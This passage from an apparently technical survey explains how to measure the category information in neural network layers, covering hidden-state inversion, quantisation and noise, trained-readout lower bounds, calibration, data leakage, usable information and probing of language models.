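*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes stored hidden states as a functionally lossless copy of the user's input. How easily someone can recover the input depends on what they have access to. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, needs the model's weights and the states at every position of a layer. It recovers the prompt from left to right, adding candidate tokens to the part already recovered until one reproduces the next state. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, an early, fairly small language model, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

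Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, had less success with a different search on the same model. Their method adjusts a continuous vector until it reproduces the target state, then looks for a matching token nearby. On ten-token excerpts from web pages, it recovered 66.9% of the prompts exactly, and 97.5% with more search steps and more candidate tokens. A faster setting recovered 35% of the web excerpts and 10% of those from Wikipedia. SIPIT recovered all of the 100 web excerpts on which they compared the methods. Most failures of the continuous search involved common function words, and the right token was usually among the nearest candidates, so the search had missed information that was in the states.

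Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, argues that transformers are not invertible in the strict sense, because their components are many-to-one. Layer normalisation, for instance, subtracts the mean of a vector, so it gives (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) the same output. Badger accepts that a model is almost certain to be invertible on any finite set of actual inputs, and proposes a practical test of whether the inverse can be found with a reasonable amount of computation. Badger trained decoders to reconstruct texts of up to 512 tokens from the last token's vector alone. They got 5.0% of the tokens right for a trained transformer, 4.7% for an untrained one, and 33.5% for an encoder trained to reproduce its input.

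These findings are compatible because the theorem from Nikolaou and colleagues is about the states that actual prompts produce, while the recovery experiments measure how well a particular method works with a given amount of data and computing time. Layer normalisation merges some pairs of vectors, but the theorem implies that two prompts almost never produce such a pair. Badger's decoders also had a much harder task than SIPIT, with one vector for a long text instead of one per token. I(Y;R) averages over the inputs that occur and assumes an ideal observer, so only injectivity on those inputs matters for it. A recovery rate of 5% is therefore consistent with a coding cost of zero.

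### Discarding part of the layer

One way to break the tie is to score only what a later step receives, such as an average over positions or the state at a single token. The score then shows how much category information a system would lose by storing this summary instead of the input.

Averaging fixed word vectors loses word order. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same average whatever the weights, so a label that depends on who bit whom can't be recovered from it. In a deeper layer, each word's vector also depends on its context, so the two averages will generally differ. Pooling therefore doesn't always lose information. Goldfeld and colleagues found a digit classifier to be nearly injective on its test images even though two of its layers keep only the largest value in each small patch.

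If only one token position is kept in a decoder-only model, the state at the last position still determines the whole prompt, but the state at an earlier position determines only the text up to that point. In the review "The food was cold, but I loved it", the state at "cold" does not depend on the verdict that follows. Scores at successive positions show where in the text the category information becomes available. They cannot be used to compare models, because an injective layer of an untrained network gives the same scores.

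### Rounding the activities

Computers store activities to finite precision, and engineers often round them further to save memory, a step called quantisation. Scoring the rounded layer shows how much category information survives at a given precision. In the example with eight photographs, rounding that merges 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on leaves 1 bit in the ordered layer and none in the scrambled one. Where the rounding boundaries fall also matters. If rounding instead merges 2 with 3, 4 with 5 and 6 with 7, the ordered layer scores 0.75 bits and the scrambled layer 0.25.

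In wide layers, only very coarse rounding merges different activities. Von Strauss proves that no two activities can merge if the rounding step is smaller than δ/√d, where δ is the smallest distance between any two activities and d is the number of units. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a set of up to 100,000 texts, rounding to 8 bits per unit produced no collisions, and rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. Even these collisions lose category information only if the merged texts have different category probabilities. Goldfeld and colleagues rounded each unit in their digit classifier to one of two values, and nearly all of the 10,000 test images remained distinct.

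Rounding the weights still lets the activities differ slightly from one prompt to the next, which is why Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights.

### Adding noise to the layer

With noise, the score measures how much category information survives disturbances of a given size. The noise has to be added at the layer being scored. Ambiguous labels and grainy photographs lower the maximum possible score, but an injective layer still reaches that maximum. Likewise, if only the first hidden layer is noisy, every later layer that is an injective function of it has the same score as the first.

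The ordered and scrambled layers show the effect. Suppose that noise shifts the unit's value up by one with probability 0.1 and down by one with probability 0.1, so that readings of 0 and 9 become possible. In the ordered layer only the readings 4 and 5 are now ambiguous. Each occurs with probability 1/8 and comes from the other category 10% of the time, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. Therefore

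I(Y;R) = 1 − 2/8 × 0.469 = 0.883 bits

In the scrambled layer, each reading from 2 to 7 comes from the other category 20% of the time, which leaves 0.722 bits. The readings 1 and 8 each occur with probability 0.1125 and leave 0.503 bits, and 0 and 9 are unambiguous:

I(Y;R) = 1 − 6/8 × 0.722 − 0.225 × 0.503 = 0.345 bits

Other noise levels give the following scores:

| Probability of a shift | Ordered layer (bits) | Scrambled layer (bits) |
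|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.02 | 0.980 | 0.874 |
| 0.2 | 0.883 | 0.345 |
| 0.5 | 0.797 | 0.078 |

With the noise, the arrangement of the classes affects the mutual information, because neighbouring values can be mistaken for each other. In the scrambled layer, every value's neighbours belong to the other category.

The type of noise determines whether the scale of the activities matters. With Gaussian noise of fixed size, multiplying all activities by 100 makes the distance between them 100 times larger, measured in standard deviations of the noise. With Poisson-like noise, a common model of nerve cells in which the variance equals the mean, this distance grows only tenfold. Gaussian dropout multiplies each activity by a random factor centred on one, so the noise grows in proportion to the activity and rescaling changes nothing. Von Strauss found that the average size of the hidden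 states grows with depth in Llama and Qwen models, so fixed noise would favour the deeper layers because of their scale alone, unless the user first brings all layers to a common scale.

Ordinary dropout, which switches off random units during training, is less useful for breaking ties. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (Adilova, Geiger and Fischer, 2023) proves that ordinary dropout leaves I(S;R) infinite for continuous inputs unless it blocks all information flow. Continuous noise, such as Gaussian dropout, makes I(S;R) finite under mild conditions. For discrete inputs, a single surviving unit can be enough to identify the input, so ordinary dropout barely lowers the category information.

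It also matters whether the noise is part of the network or added only for measurement. Goldfeld and colleagues add Gaussian noise to every hidden layer during both training and use. Each layer receives the noisy output of the one before, so category information still cannot rise with depth. If a user instead adds noise separately to each layer of a trained network, the noisy layers no longer form a chain, and a later layer may score higher than an earlier one.

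Goldfeld and colleagues recommend starting with the noise level that performs best on held-out data and raising it if the estimate would otherwise need too many samples. Their digit classifier made about 50 errors without noise, 51 with a standard deviation of 0.1, 86 with 0.2 and 2,200 with 0.5. A score computed with a standard deviation of 0.5 would describe a network that no longer classifies digits reliably.

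The noise level can also change which layer scores higher. Suppose one layer puts all cats at 0 and all dogs at 1. Another puts three quarters of the cats at 0, three quarters of the dogs at 100, the remaining cats at 50, and the remaining dogs at 50.01. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.001, both layers carry practically 1 bit. At 0.1, the first still carries 1 bit, but the second carries 0.75. At 5, the first carries less than 0.01 bits, and the second carries 0.75. Neither layer is better in general, so a comparison should report scores over a range of noise levels unless the application fixes the noise level.

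### Limiting the readout

The remaining option is to leave the layer unchanged and restrict the observer. One can restrict the form of the readout, for example to linear functions, which gives the usable information, or restrict the amount of data the observer learns from. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) takes the second approach in response to the 2020 result. Its observer starts with prior beliefs, updates them on a given number of labelled examples, and then predicts new labels with and without the representation. The score is the reduction in cross-entropy from using the representation, which measures how much an observer new to the task could extract from the layer after seeing that many examples.

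This score can distinguish injective layers because the data processing inequality does not apply to it. Processing can make information easier to learn, so a layer can score higher than the raw input. The score can also be negative. With very few examples, the observer overfit to high-dimensional vectors such as BERT's and made worse predictions than if it had ignored the vectors. If the observer's possible beliefs include the true distribution, the score approaches I(Y;R) as the number of examples grows, and injective layers tie again.

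## Estimating a layer's information with a trained readout

Computing I(Y;R) exactly requires P(Y|r), the true category probabilities given each activity r, which nobody knows for a real network. A trained readout approximates them. The standard procedure is to freeze the network, run labelled inputs through it and store the chosen layer's activities. One then trains the readout on one part of the stored data and measures its cross-entropy L on another. The estimate, H(Y) − L, is a lower bound on I(Y;R).

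### The lower bound

In Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's decomposition, the expected cross-entropy exceeds H(Y|R) by the decoding cost, which is never negative. The bound follows in two lines:

L − H(Y|R) = ∫ P(r) D(P(Y|r) ‖ g(Y|r)) dr ≥ 0

I(Y;R) = H(Y) − H(Y|R) ≥ H(Y) − L

The gap between I(Y;R) and the bound is exactly the decoding cost, so an imperfect readout understates the information.

Barber and Agakov (2003), in *The IM Algorithm*, derived this bound for signals sent over noisy channels. They wanted the encoder that transmits the most information but could rarely compute the mutual information, so they maximised the bound instead, alternating between improving the decoder and the encoder. For a frozen network the encoder is fixed, so only the decoder has to be trained. *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) notes that the bound does not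 require the conditional density of the observations. Here that density would be P(r|y), which is very hard to estimate for a layer with thousands of units.

### Collecting and splitting the activities

The stored activities should be those the network produces in normal use, because small differences in preparing the input can change the score. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), a processing step inserted the start-of-text marker twice, and a readout on the hidden states of a Mistral language model performed at chance. Correcting the error changed the score and the choice of layer. If the score assumes noise or rounding, these have to be applied before the readout is trained.

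The data are then divided into a training set for fitting the readout, a validation set for choosing between readouts, and a test set for measuring the final cross-entropy. The test inputs must be new to the network as well as to the readout, because a network that has memorised the labels of its training photographs may separate those photographs in its hidden layers much better than it separates new ones.

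All data from one source, such as the frames of a video, the scans of a patient or the noisy copies of one activity, should go into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the readout can match a test example to a near-duplicate in the training set and reuse its label. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, trained a readout to predict from a language model's hidden states whether the model had answered a question correctly. Their dataset contains several questions about each person. For a Llama model, the AUROC (the probability that the readout ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing) was about 0.75 when all questions about a person stayed in the same set, and 0.90 when the questions were split at random. The two tests also averaged over splits differently, so leakage may not explain the whole increase. But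 a second detector gained less than 0.03 from the same change.

Published studies often do not state the unit by which they split their data. *The Neighbour's Label* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of dialogue models and found that 22 did not state it clearly. Another four had definitely split by individual row, so parts of the same dialogue could appear in both training and test data.

Holding out whole groups helps only if the groups match the part of the input that determines the label. In *KinyaMed* (2026), an evaluation set held out whole families of rows, and none of its texts appeared verbatim in training. However, the label depended on a phrase within the text, and all 114,321 evaluation rows used phrases that also occurred in training.

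Leakage can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* used pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. When a random split separated the two examples in a pair, a readout on one layer had 24% accuracy, far below chance, because the most similar training example had the wrong label. Keeping each pair together raised the accuracy to 56%.

In other cases the effect is small. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained readouts to distinguish language models fine-tuned on correct answers from models fine-tuned on incorrect ones. Grouping the examples by question lowered the AUROC by less than 0.007 for most models and by at most 0.019. Zolfaghari also repeated the analysis with shuffled labels, which should remove any real relation between activations and labels. Such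 a test can expose near-duplicates only if all copies of a source get the same random label. An information estimate clearly above zero then shows that information is leaking between the training and test sets.

### Fitting and selecting the readout

The simplest readout is logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the activities for each category and converts the sums into probabilities. A small neural network can also use nonlinear combinations of the activities. Pimentel and colleagues recommend whichever readout performs best, however complex, because it gives the tightest lower bound on I(Y;R). Restricting the readout instead estimates how much information is easy to extract.

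The bound can be very loose, as the ordered and scrambled layers with eight photographs show. Both layers carry 1 bit. Logistic regression can bring the bound arbitrarily close to 1 bit for the ordered layer, but to only 0.035 bits at best for the scrambled layer, where cats and dogs alternate.

Flexible readouts overfit more easily, but even a linear one can overfit a wide layer. If the layer has more units than there are training examples, a linear readout can usually fit every training label. Unrestrained training then keeps increasing the weights, which makes the predictions increasingly confident. Common remedies are a penalty on the squared size of the weights and early stopping. Any rescaling of the activities should also be fitted on the training set alone, as Zolfaghari did, so that no information about the test set enters the readout.

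The validation set determines the type of readout, the strength of the penalty and the stopping point. The criterion should be cross-entropy rather than accuracy, because the lowest held-out cross-entropy corresponds to the highest information estimate, as *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) points out. Recalibrating each candidate first is better still. In their 2025 work on early stopping, Berta and colleagues analysed a linear readout for two categories with bell-shaped distributions. The direction of its weight vector alone determines how well it distinguishes the categories, and the vector's length determines how confident its predictions are. The penalty that gives the best direction generally gives the wrong length, but recalibration easily corrects the length afterwards. Selecting by recalibrated validation loss reduced the final test loss on most of their 65 larger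 tabular datasets, though results on small datasets were noisier.

These choices should not depend on the test set. If twenty readouts are equally good and their test estimates have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.02 nats, the highest estimate will on average be almost 0.04 nats too high.

### Calibration and refinement

The split into calibration and refinement error also applies to a trained readout. If G = g(R) denotes the readout's output, the refinement error is H(Y|G), and therefore

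H(Y) − L = I(Y;G) − calibration error

A readout can understate the layer's information because its output carries less category information than the layer, or because its probabilities are wrong. Recalibration can correct the probabilities.

Temperature scaling fits a single factor and changes neither the order of the probabilities nor the accuracy. The original probabilities can be recovered from the rescaled ones, so I(Y;G) does not change either. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) concludes that temperature scaling can improve expected log loss only by lowering calibration error.

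More flexible methods can correct more complicated errors. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of recalibration methods on nearly 2,000 combinations of dataset and model. For problems with more than two classes, structured matrix scaling performed best on average. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) treats recalibration as a second, small classification problem with the log-probabilities as inputs. The method first applies temperature scaling, then fits a matrix with penalties on its entries. Without suitable penalties, matrix scaling overfits. In the *CalArena* comparison, it barely improved on temperature scaling, even though it has 110 parameters for ten classes and temperature scaling has one.

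In the same comparison, methods that sort the outputs into bins and assign one value to each bin often made the predictions worse, even though they scored well on a common measure of calibration. Binning can lower I(Y;G) because it merges different outputs. Recalibration should therefore be judged by the change in loss on held-out data. It has to be fitted on the validation set or on a separate set reserved for it, never on the test set.

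### A ten-class example

The numbers in this example are invented. A layer of an image classifier is to be scored on ten equally frequent classes, so H(Y) = ln 10 = 2.303 nats. A readout trained on the frozen layer has a test cross-entropy of 0.40 nats. Temperature scaling, fitted on the validation set, reduces it to 0.25 nats. The two bounds are

before recalibration: I(Y;R) ≥ 2.303 − 0.40 = 1.90 nats

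after recalibration: I(Y;R) ≥ 2.303 − 0.25 = 2.05 nats

The bound rises from 2.75 to 2.96 bits, out of a possible 3.32, although the layer has not changed. The first readout had a calibration error of at least 0.15 nats, which made the layer seem to contain less information than it does.

A simple pattern of errors would produce these figures. Suppose the readout classifies 96.1% of the images correctly, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other nine classes. If it always assigns 99.97% probability to its chosen class and divides the rest equally among the others, its cross-entropy is 0.40 nats. If it assigns 96.1% instead, the cross-entropy is 0.25 nats. The higher confidence barely reduces the loss on correctly classified images, but it raises the loss on each mistake from 5.4 to 10.3 nats.

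The true value of I(Y;R) lies between 2.05 and 2.303 nats. The gap of about 0.25 nats between these bounds may be due to ambiguous images, information lost in the network, or an imperfect readout.

### Confidence intervals and learning curves

The test cross-entropy is an average over examples, so its standard error is the standard deviation of the per-example losses divided by the square root of the number of examples. In the simple version of the ten-class example, most losses are close to zero and a few are above 5 nats, so the standard deviation is 1.05 nats. With 10,000 independent test images, the standard error is about 0.01 nats, and a 95% confidence interval for the bound runs from 2.03 to 2.07 nats. With 400 images, the interval would be five times as wide.

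This calculation makes the interval too narrow if several examples come from the same source. For example, if every question had five answers with nearly identical losses, treating them as independent would shrink the interval by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which predicts whether a model's answers are correct, uses a bootstrap that resamples whole questions instead of single answers. A bootstrap draws many new test sets from the original one, with repetition, and measures how much the result varies. To compare two readouts, the study uses the same resamples for both, so that questions that are hard for both do not obscure the difference.

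In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) develop a way to use a small pilot study to estimate how much data such a comparison needs. As a rough guide, if the difference between two readouts' losses on the same example has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, detecting an average difference of 0.02 nats with 80% probability takes about 4,900 independent test examples at the usual 5% significance level.

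The confidence interval covers only the choice of test examples, so it does not show whether more training data would give a better readout. To check this, one can train the readout on increasing amounts of data, tuning and recalibrating it each time, and plot the bound on the same test set. Suppose the ten-class readout gives 1.93 nats with 10,000 training examples, 2.01 with 20,000 and 2.05 with 40,000. Each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so the curve would level off at about 2.09 nats if the pattern continued. That figure is a projection, and the established lower bound is still 2.05 nats. Even a flat curve would not prove that the bound is tight, because a nonlinear readout might keep improving after a linear one has reached its limit.

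In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) turn this kind of check into a formal procedure for a different family of estimators. They estimate the information from the whole dataset, then from each half, each third, and so on down to tenths. If the average estimate changes linearly with the number of parts, they extrapolate to an infinite amount of data and attach an error bar. If it does not, they report that the estimation has failed.

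In one test, the two variables were distorted images of the same handwritten digit, so they shared only the digit's identity, about 3.3 bits of information. From 16,384 pairs, the procedure gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits. A kink in the curve suggested that the estimate would be too low with fewer than about 4,000 pairs. The procedure takes its estimates from the training data, at the point in training where the held-out value is highest, so they can be more accurate than a held-out bound but are not guaranteed to lie below the true information.

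### Estimates above the true value and below zero

The inequality holds for the expected cross-entropy, but a test set gives only a sample average. Suppose a layer carries no information about a balanced two-way label, and a readout assigns 80% probability to one of the two categories for each input. On a test set of four examples, the readout has a 1/16 chance of favoring the correct category every time. Its average loss is then 0.22 nats, and the estimate is 0.693 − 0.22 = 0.47 nats, although the true information is zero. Overestimates this large are unlikely with large test sets.

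Other violations do not disappear with more data. The most serious comes from evaluating on the training set, because a readout that has memorised the labels gives an estimate close to H(Y) for almost any layer. H(Y) must also describe the same population as the test set, or the estimate can again be too high. For example, if 90% of the test set is cats, a readout that ignores the layer and always gives "cat" a probability of 90% has a cross-entropy of 0.325 nats. Subtracting this from 0.693 nats, the entropy of a balanced binary label, would give 0.368 nats of spurious information.

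The estimate can also be negative, which happens when the readout's cross-entropy is higher than that of a readout that ignores the layer and always outputs the class frequencies. Suppose a readout for a balanced two-way label is right 60% of the time but always reports 99% confidence. Its cross-entropy is 1.85 nats, which gives an estimate of −1.15 nats. If it always reported 60% confidence instead, the estimate would be 0.02 nats. Barber and Agakov got negative values when they compared decoders for mobile phone signals, and left a few out of a graph.

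A negative estimate is a valid lower bound but a useless one, since mutual information is never negative. It usually indicates overfitting or poor calibration, and rarely means that the layer is uninformative. If the readout gives zero probability to the correct category of even one test example, the loss is infinite and the estimate is useless. Mixing a small share of the category frequencies into every prediction prevents this. That share should be tuned on the validation set, like the readout's other settings.

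### Differences between two layers

Subtracting the bounds for two layers, A and B, gives

bound for A − bound for B = I(Y;R_A) − I(Y;R_B) − (decoding cost of A − decoding cost of B)

The last bracket can be positive or negative, so the difference between two lower bounds can overestimate or underestimate the difference in information. Pimentel and colleagues derive this error term for their comparison of contextual and fixed word vectors, and the only remedy they offer is to make both readouts as good as possible.

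As an invented example, suppose an early layer A carries 2.20 nats of information about the categories and a later layer B carries 2.10. The categories are harder to extract from A, so its readout underestimates the information by 0.15 nats, compared with 0.02 for B. The resulting lower bounds are 2.05 nats for A and 2.08 for B, so B appears to carry 0.03 nats more than A when it actually carries 0.10 nats less. Narrow confidence intervals would not reveal this error, because it comes from the readouts and not from the choice of test examples.

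If B receives its data only from A, the data processing inequality implies that A carries at least as much category information as B, so B's lower bound of 2.08 nats also applies to A. The part of the network between the two layers, followed by B's readout, is a better readout for A than the one trained on A directly. Under the same condition, a layer's lower bound can be raised to the highest one found in any later layer. Proving that information was lost between A and B would also require an upper bound on I(Y;R_B), which the cross-entropy of a trained readout does not provide.

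## Measuring only what a limited readout can use

A trained readout gives a lower bound on I(Y;R), which falls short by the amount the readout's cross-entropy loss exceeds the lowest achievable from R. One can choose a family of readouts in advance, such as all linear ones, and measure how much information about Y the best of them can extract, instead of trying to close this gap. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) calls this quantity V-information, where V is the family. Later papers also call it usable information.

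### Definition

Let f(y|r) be the probability that a readout f gives to category y when the activity is r. Usable information is the drop in the best achievable cross-entropy within the family:

H_V(Y|R) = lowest average of −ln f(y|r) that readouts in V can reach or approach

I_V(R→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|R)

H_V(Y) is the lowest cross-entropy the family can reach without seeing the layer. Xu and colleagues require that a readout can always ignore the layer and output a fixed prediction, which guarantees the score is never negative. A linear readout can do this by setting its weights to zero and keeping only a constant term for each category.

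With these constant terms, the best prediction without the layer is the class frequencies, so H_V(Y) = H(Y). Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's decomposition then gives

I_V(R→Y) = I(Y;R) − lowest decoding cost in V

The decoding loss that no readout in the family can avoid is now part of the measured quantity, not an estimation error. A larger family has a smaller unavoidable loss and therefore a higher score. If every possible readout is allowed, the score is I(Y;R). In the example with two layers and eight photographs, the linear usable information is 1 bit for the ordered layer and 0.035 bits for the scrambled one, so the two injective layers no longer have the same score.

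### How computation can increase usable information

Xu and colleagues use encrypted messages to illustrate the difference between usable information and mutual information. An encrypted message determines the original text, so both have the same mutual information with, say, the topic. A program for classifying ordinary text can find the topic in the original but almost nothing in the encrypted version. Decryption therefore creates usable information for this family of programs, even though it adds no mutual information.

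The data processing inequality can fail for a restricted family of readouts because its proof assumes an observer who can carry out the processing. Someone with an encrypted message and unlimited computing power could decrypt it and then do whatever a reader of the original does. The inequality still holds for a restricted family if applying the processing step and then any readout in the family is itself a readout in the family. Linear readouts of an image don't meet this condition because they cannot apply the network's nonlinear layers first.

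In Tavakoli and Bose's example, the label is a noisy product of two random signs. A linear readout of the signs extracts no information about the label, but if a hidden unit computes their product, a linear readout of that unit extracts all 0.531 bits.

A theorem in *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources* (2026) covers readers that can inspect only a limited number of positions in a stored code. An invertible recoding can preserve all the information and still leave such a reader wrong half the time on every yes-or-no question about the individual stored bits. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about training data in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. The output of a good pseudorandom generator contains no more information than its short seed, but without the seed no efficient algorithm can tell it from true randomness. They conclude that a theory of learning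 must specify the observer's computing power.

### Advantages and costs

A score based on a fixed family can rise with depth, which fits the usual description of a network as making categories progressively easier to read. It is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that if no log-probability is larger than B in size, the error of an estimate from N examples is, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, no more than

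4 × (complexity of V) + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

The complexity term measures how well the family can fit random noise, and it typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The theorem applies to readouts fitted and scored on the same data, so it requires no test set.

The guarantee is loose in practice. If the readouts give every category at least about 0.7% probability, B is 5, and with 10,000 examples and 95% confidence the second term alone is 0.27 nats. In the earlier ten-class example, 10,000 test images gave an interval of ±0.02 nats, although that interval applies only to the fitted readout, not to the best one in the family.

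The main drawback is that the score, and even the ranking of layers, depends on the family of readouts. For example, readouts that can use only whether a unit's value is odd or even reverse the ranking given by linear readouts. They extract the full bit from the scrambled layer but nothing from the ordered layer, because cats and dogs each have two odd and two even values there.

Some fairness methods train a representation to hide a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from an adversary that tries to predict it. Xu and colleagues found that, on three standard datasets, these representations hid the attribute well from the type of neural network used as the adversary in training, but other types of network could still extract it. A low usable information score therefore does not show that the information is absent.

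### Choosing the family

Linear readouts are the usual choice. They suit the last hidden layer because the final step of most classifiers is linear, apart from the conversion into probabilities. A linear readout therefore measures what that step could extract with the best possible weights. This argument does not apply to earlier layers, because they feed into nonlinear ones.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) generalise the argument in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*. To find out how much information a component of a network could use, they give the readout the same architecture as that component. They tested this on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different words. As the readout, they trained a single new attention head to recover the grammatical tree of a sentence.

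The researchers estimated that an English sentence carries 31.2 bits about its tree. The readout extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, all pretrained language models, and far less from an untrained model. A more restricted readout, in which two of the head's weight matrices had to be equal, recovered at most 23 bits. A family of readouts narrower than the real component can therefore considerably understate how much information the component could use.

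A component may not use all the information it could use. Pimentel and colleagues found that none of BERT's own attention heads produced weights that closely resembled grammatical trees. Several heads may jointly represent grammar, so the result does not show that BERT does not use it.

One can extend the principle from a single component to all the remaining layers of a classifier. The family for a given layer then consists of every function the later layers could compute with any choice of weights. With this family, usable information cannot increase with depth, because the previous layer can always apply the trained layer between them and then use the same readout. Scores can therefore rise with depth only if the family does not shrink as the remaining network gets shorter.

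The Bayesian approach of Pimentel and Cotterell limits the observer's data instead. Its score after N labelled examples d_N is the difference between two of the observer's cross-entropies:

I_θ(R→Y|d_N) = H_θ(Y|d_N) − H_θ(Y|R,d_N)

The score weights each case by its true probability, so mistaken beliefs can make it negative. Suppose two fair coins are independent, but an observer believes that they match two thirds of the time. Predicting one coin from the other then gives an average log loss of 1.085 bits, compared with 1 bit when the observer ignores the other coin, so the score is −0.085 bits.

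Pimentel and Cotterell object that limiting the form of the readout, for example to linear functions, is arbitrary. They instead plot the score against the number of examples, from one to a whole annotated corpus. In English part-of-speech tagging, ALBERT's information was the easiest to extract. Random word vectors scored far below ordinary fixed word vectors at first but slowly approached them as the number of examples grew, as one would expect if both identify the word. The choice of family still matters, because if none of the observer's possible beliefs matches the true distribution, the score converges to the usable information of the family those beliefs form.

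### What a layer adds to a baseline

Researchers often want to know what a layer R adds to a simpler representation B, such as fixed word vectors. Subtracting the baseline's score from the layer's, I_V(R→Y) − I_V(B→Y), can be misleading if the two capture different aspects of the category. Suppose two independent yes-or-no properties define four equally likely categories. If the baseline reveals only the first property and the layer reveals only the second, each provides 1 bit and the difference is zero, even though the layer contains everything the baseline lacks.

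Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this problem by giving the baseline to both readouts:

I_V(R→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,R)

The first readout receives the baseline and a vector of zeros, and the second receives the baseline and the layer. In the four-category example, the second readout's cross-entropy is lower by 1 bit, which is the amount of information the layer adds. The layer's score is not reduced for lacking information that the baseline already provides.

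Hewitt and colleagues applied linear readouts to the layers of RoBERTa, with the model's initial word vectors as the baseline. When they simply subtracted the baseline score from each layer's score, part-of-speech information appeared to decline in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the part-of-speech information not available from the word vectors persisted much deeper into the network. The decline was mainly a loss of information that the word vectors already contained.

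Results were similar for ELMo, an older language model. For coarse parts of speech, subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. For named entities and sentiment in RoBERTa, conditioning did not change the trend across layers. The choice of baseline matters as much here as for floors based on simple input features.

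The same quantity can compare layers from two networks. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) trains a map from a layer of one network to a layer of another, then applies the second network's readout. Any resulting increase in cross-entropy is the conditional usable information that the second layer adds to the first, for a family consisting of that readout with and without the available maps. In experiments with 58 vision models, a map often worked well in only one direction, so a good result in one direction does not show that two layers are equivalent.

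### Decodable and used information in language models

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, compare what a trained readout can extract with what the model's own output layer extracts. They study membership inference, which tries to determine whether a text was in a model's training data. Training may leave traces in the hidden states, or it may change how well the model reads them. The category here is the correct next token, so there are thousands of classes. At each layer, the researchers compute

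decodable score D = loss from token frequencies − loss of a trained linear probe

used score U = loss from token frequencies − loss of the model's output layer

gap G = D − U

All losses are cross-entropies in nats. To obtain U at an earlier layer, Dai and colleagues use the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers and applies the final normalisation and output matrix to the hidden state.

The main experiments used Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, and solutions to mathematics problems from two collections, AIME and Olympia Math. The model had been trained on half of the evaluated problems, called members. Each random draw contained only 32 AIME problems or 64 Olympia Math problems. Both the probes and the output layer were restricted to the tokens that occurred in the data, 1,328 for AIME and 2,630 for Olympia Math, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. Cross-validation kept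 all the tokens of a problem in the same fold. A further experiment used Qwen2-7B and texts separated by date.

Before the additional training, the decodable score was already positive in the early layers and rose until it levelled off. The used score started below zero, meaning the output layer's predictions from early states were worse than predictions from token frequencies alone. In deeper layers, it caught up with the decodable score.

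Dai and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning on the members with two reinforcement learning methods, which reward the model for reconstructing texts to reveal which ones it was trained on. The decodable score changed by only −0.10 to +0.05 nats across all the methods. Fine-tuning changed the used score slightly, but reinforcement learning lowered it by as much as 0.83 nats in later layers.

The drop was smaller for members than for non-members. With one of the reinforcement learning methods, the difference at the final layer was 0.18 nats for AIME and 0.20 for Olympia Math, but the decodable score showed no comparable difference. Dai and colleagues conclude that these methods reveal membership mainly through the readout. Ordinary fine-tuning produced member-specific changes in both scores, and these changes grew with repeated training.

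The used score can drop without larger changes in the output matrix if the hidden states move away from the directions that the matrix uses. A newly trained probe can adapt to such a move.

### How closely the gap matches the decoding cost

Subtracting the probe's expected loss from the output layer's cancels H(Y|R) and leaves

G = decoding cost of the output layer − decoding cost of the probe

The expected gap is therefore a lower bound on the output layer's decoding cost, and would equal it only if the probe were perfect.

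Dai and colleagues also tried a tuned lens, which learns a linear map with a constant term for each layer so that the output layer can reproduce the model's final predictions. They rejected it for the used score because it measures how well a layer can be mapped to the final prediction, and because it introduced a difference between members and non-members even at layer 0. It is still useful for judging the decodable score, because it received the same hidden state as the probe and scored higher at every layer, which shows that the probe missed some of the available information.

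The gap should be easiest to interpret at the final layer, where the logit lens is the model's actual readout. But the probe has to learn from a few dozen problems what the output layer learned from an enormous amount of text. Dai and colleagues expect a negative gap at this layer because the probe has limited capacity. A decoding cost cannot be negative, so a negative gap means only that the probe is worse than the output layer.

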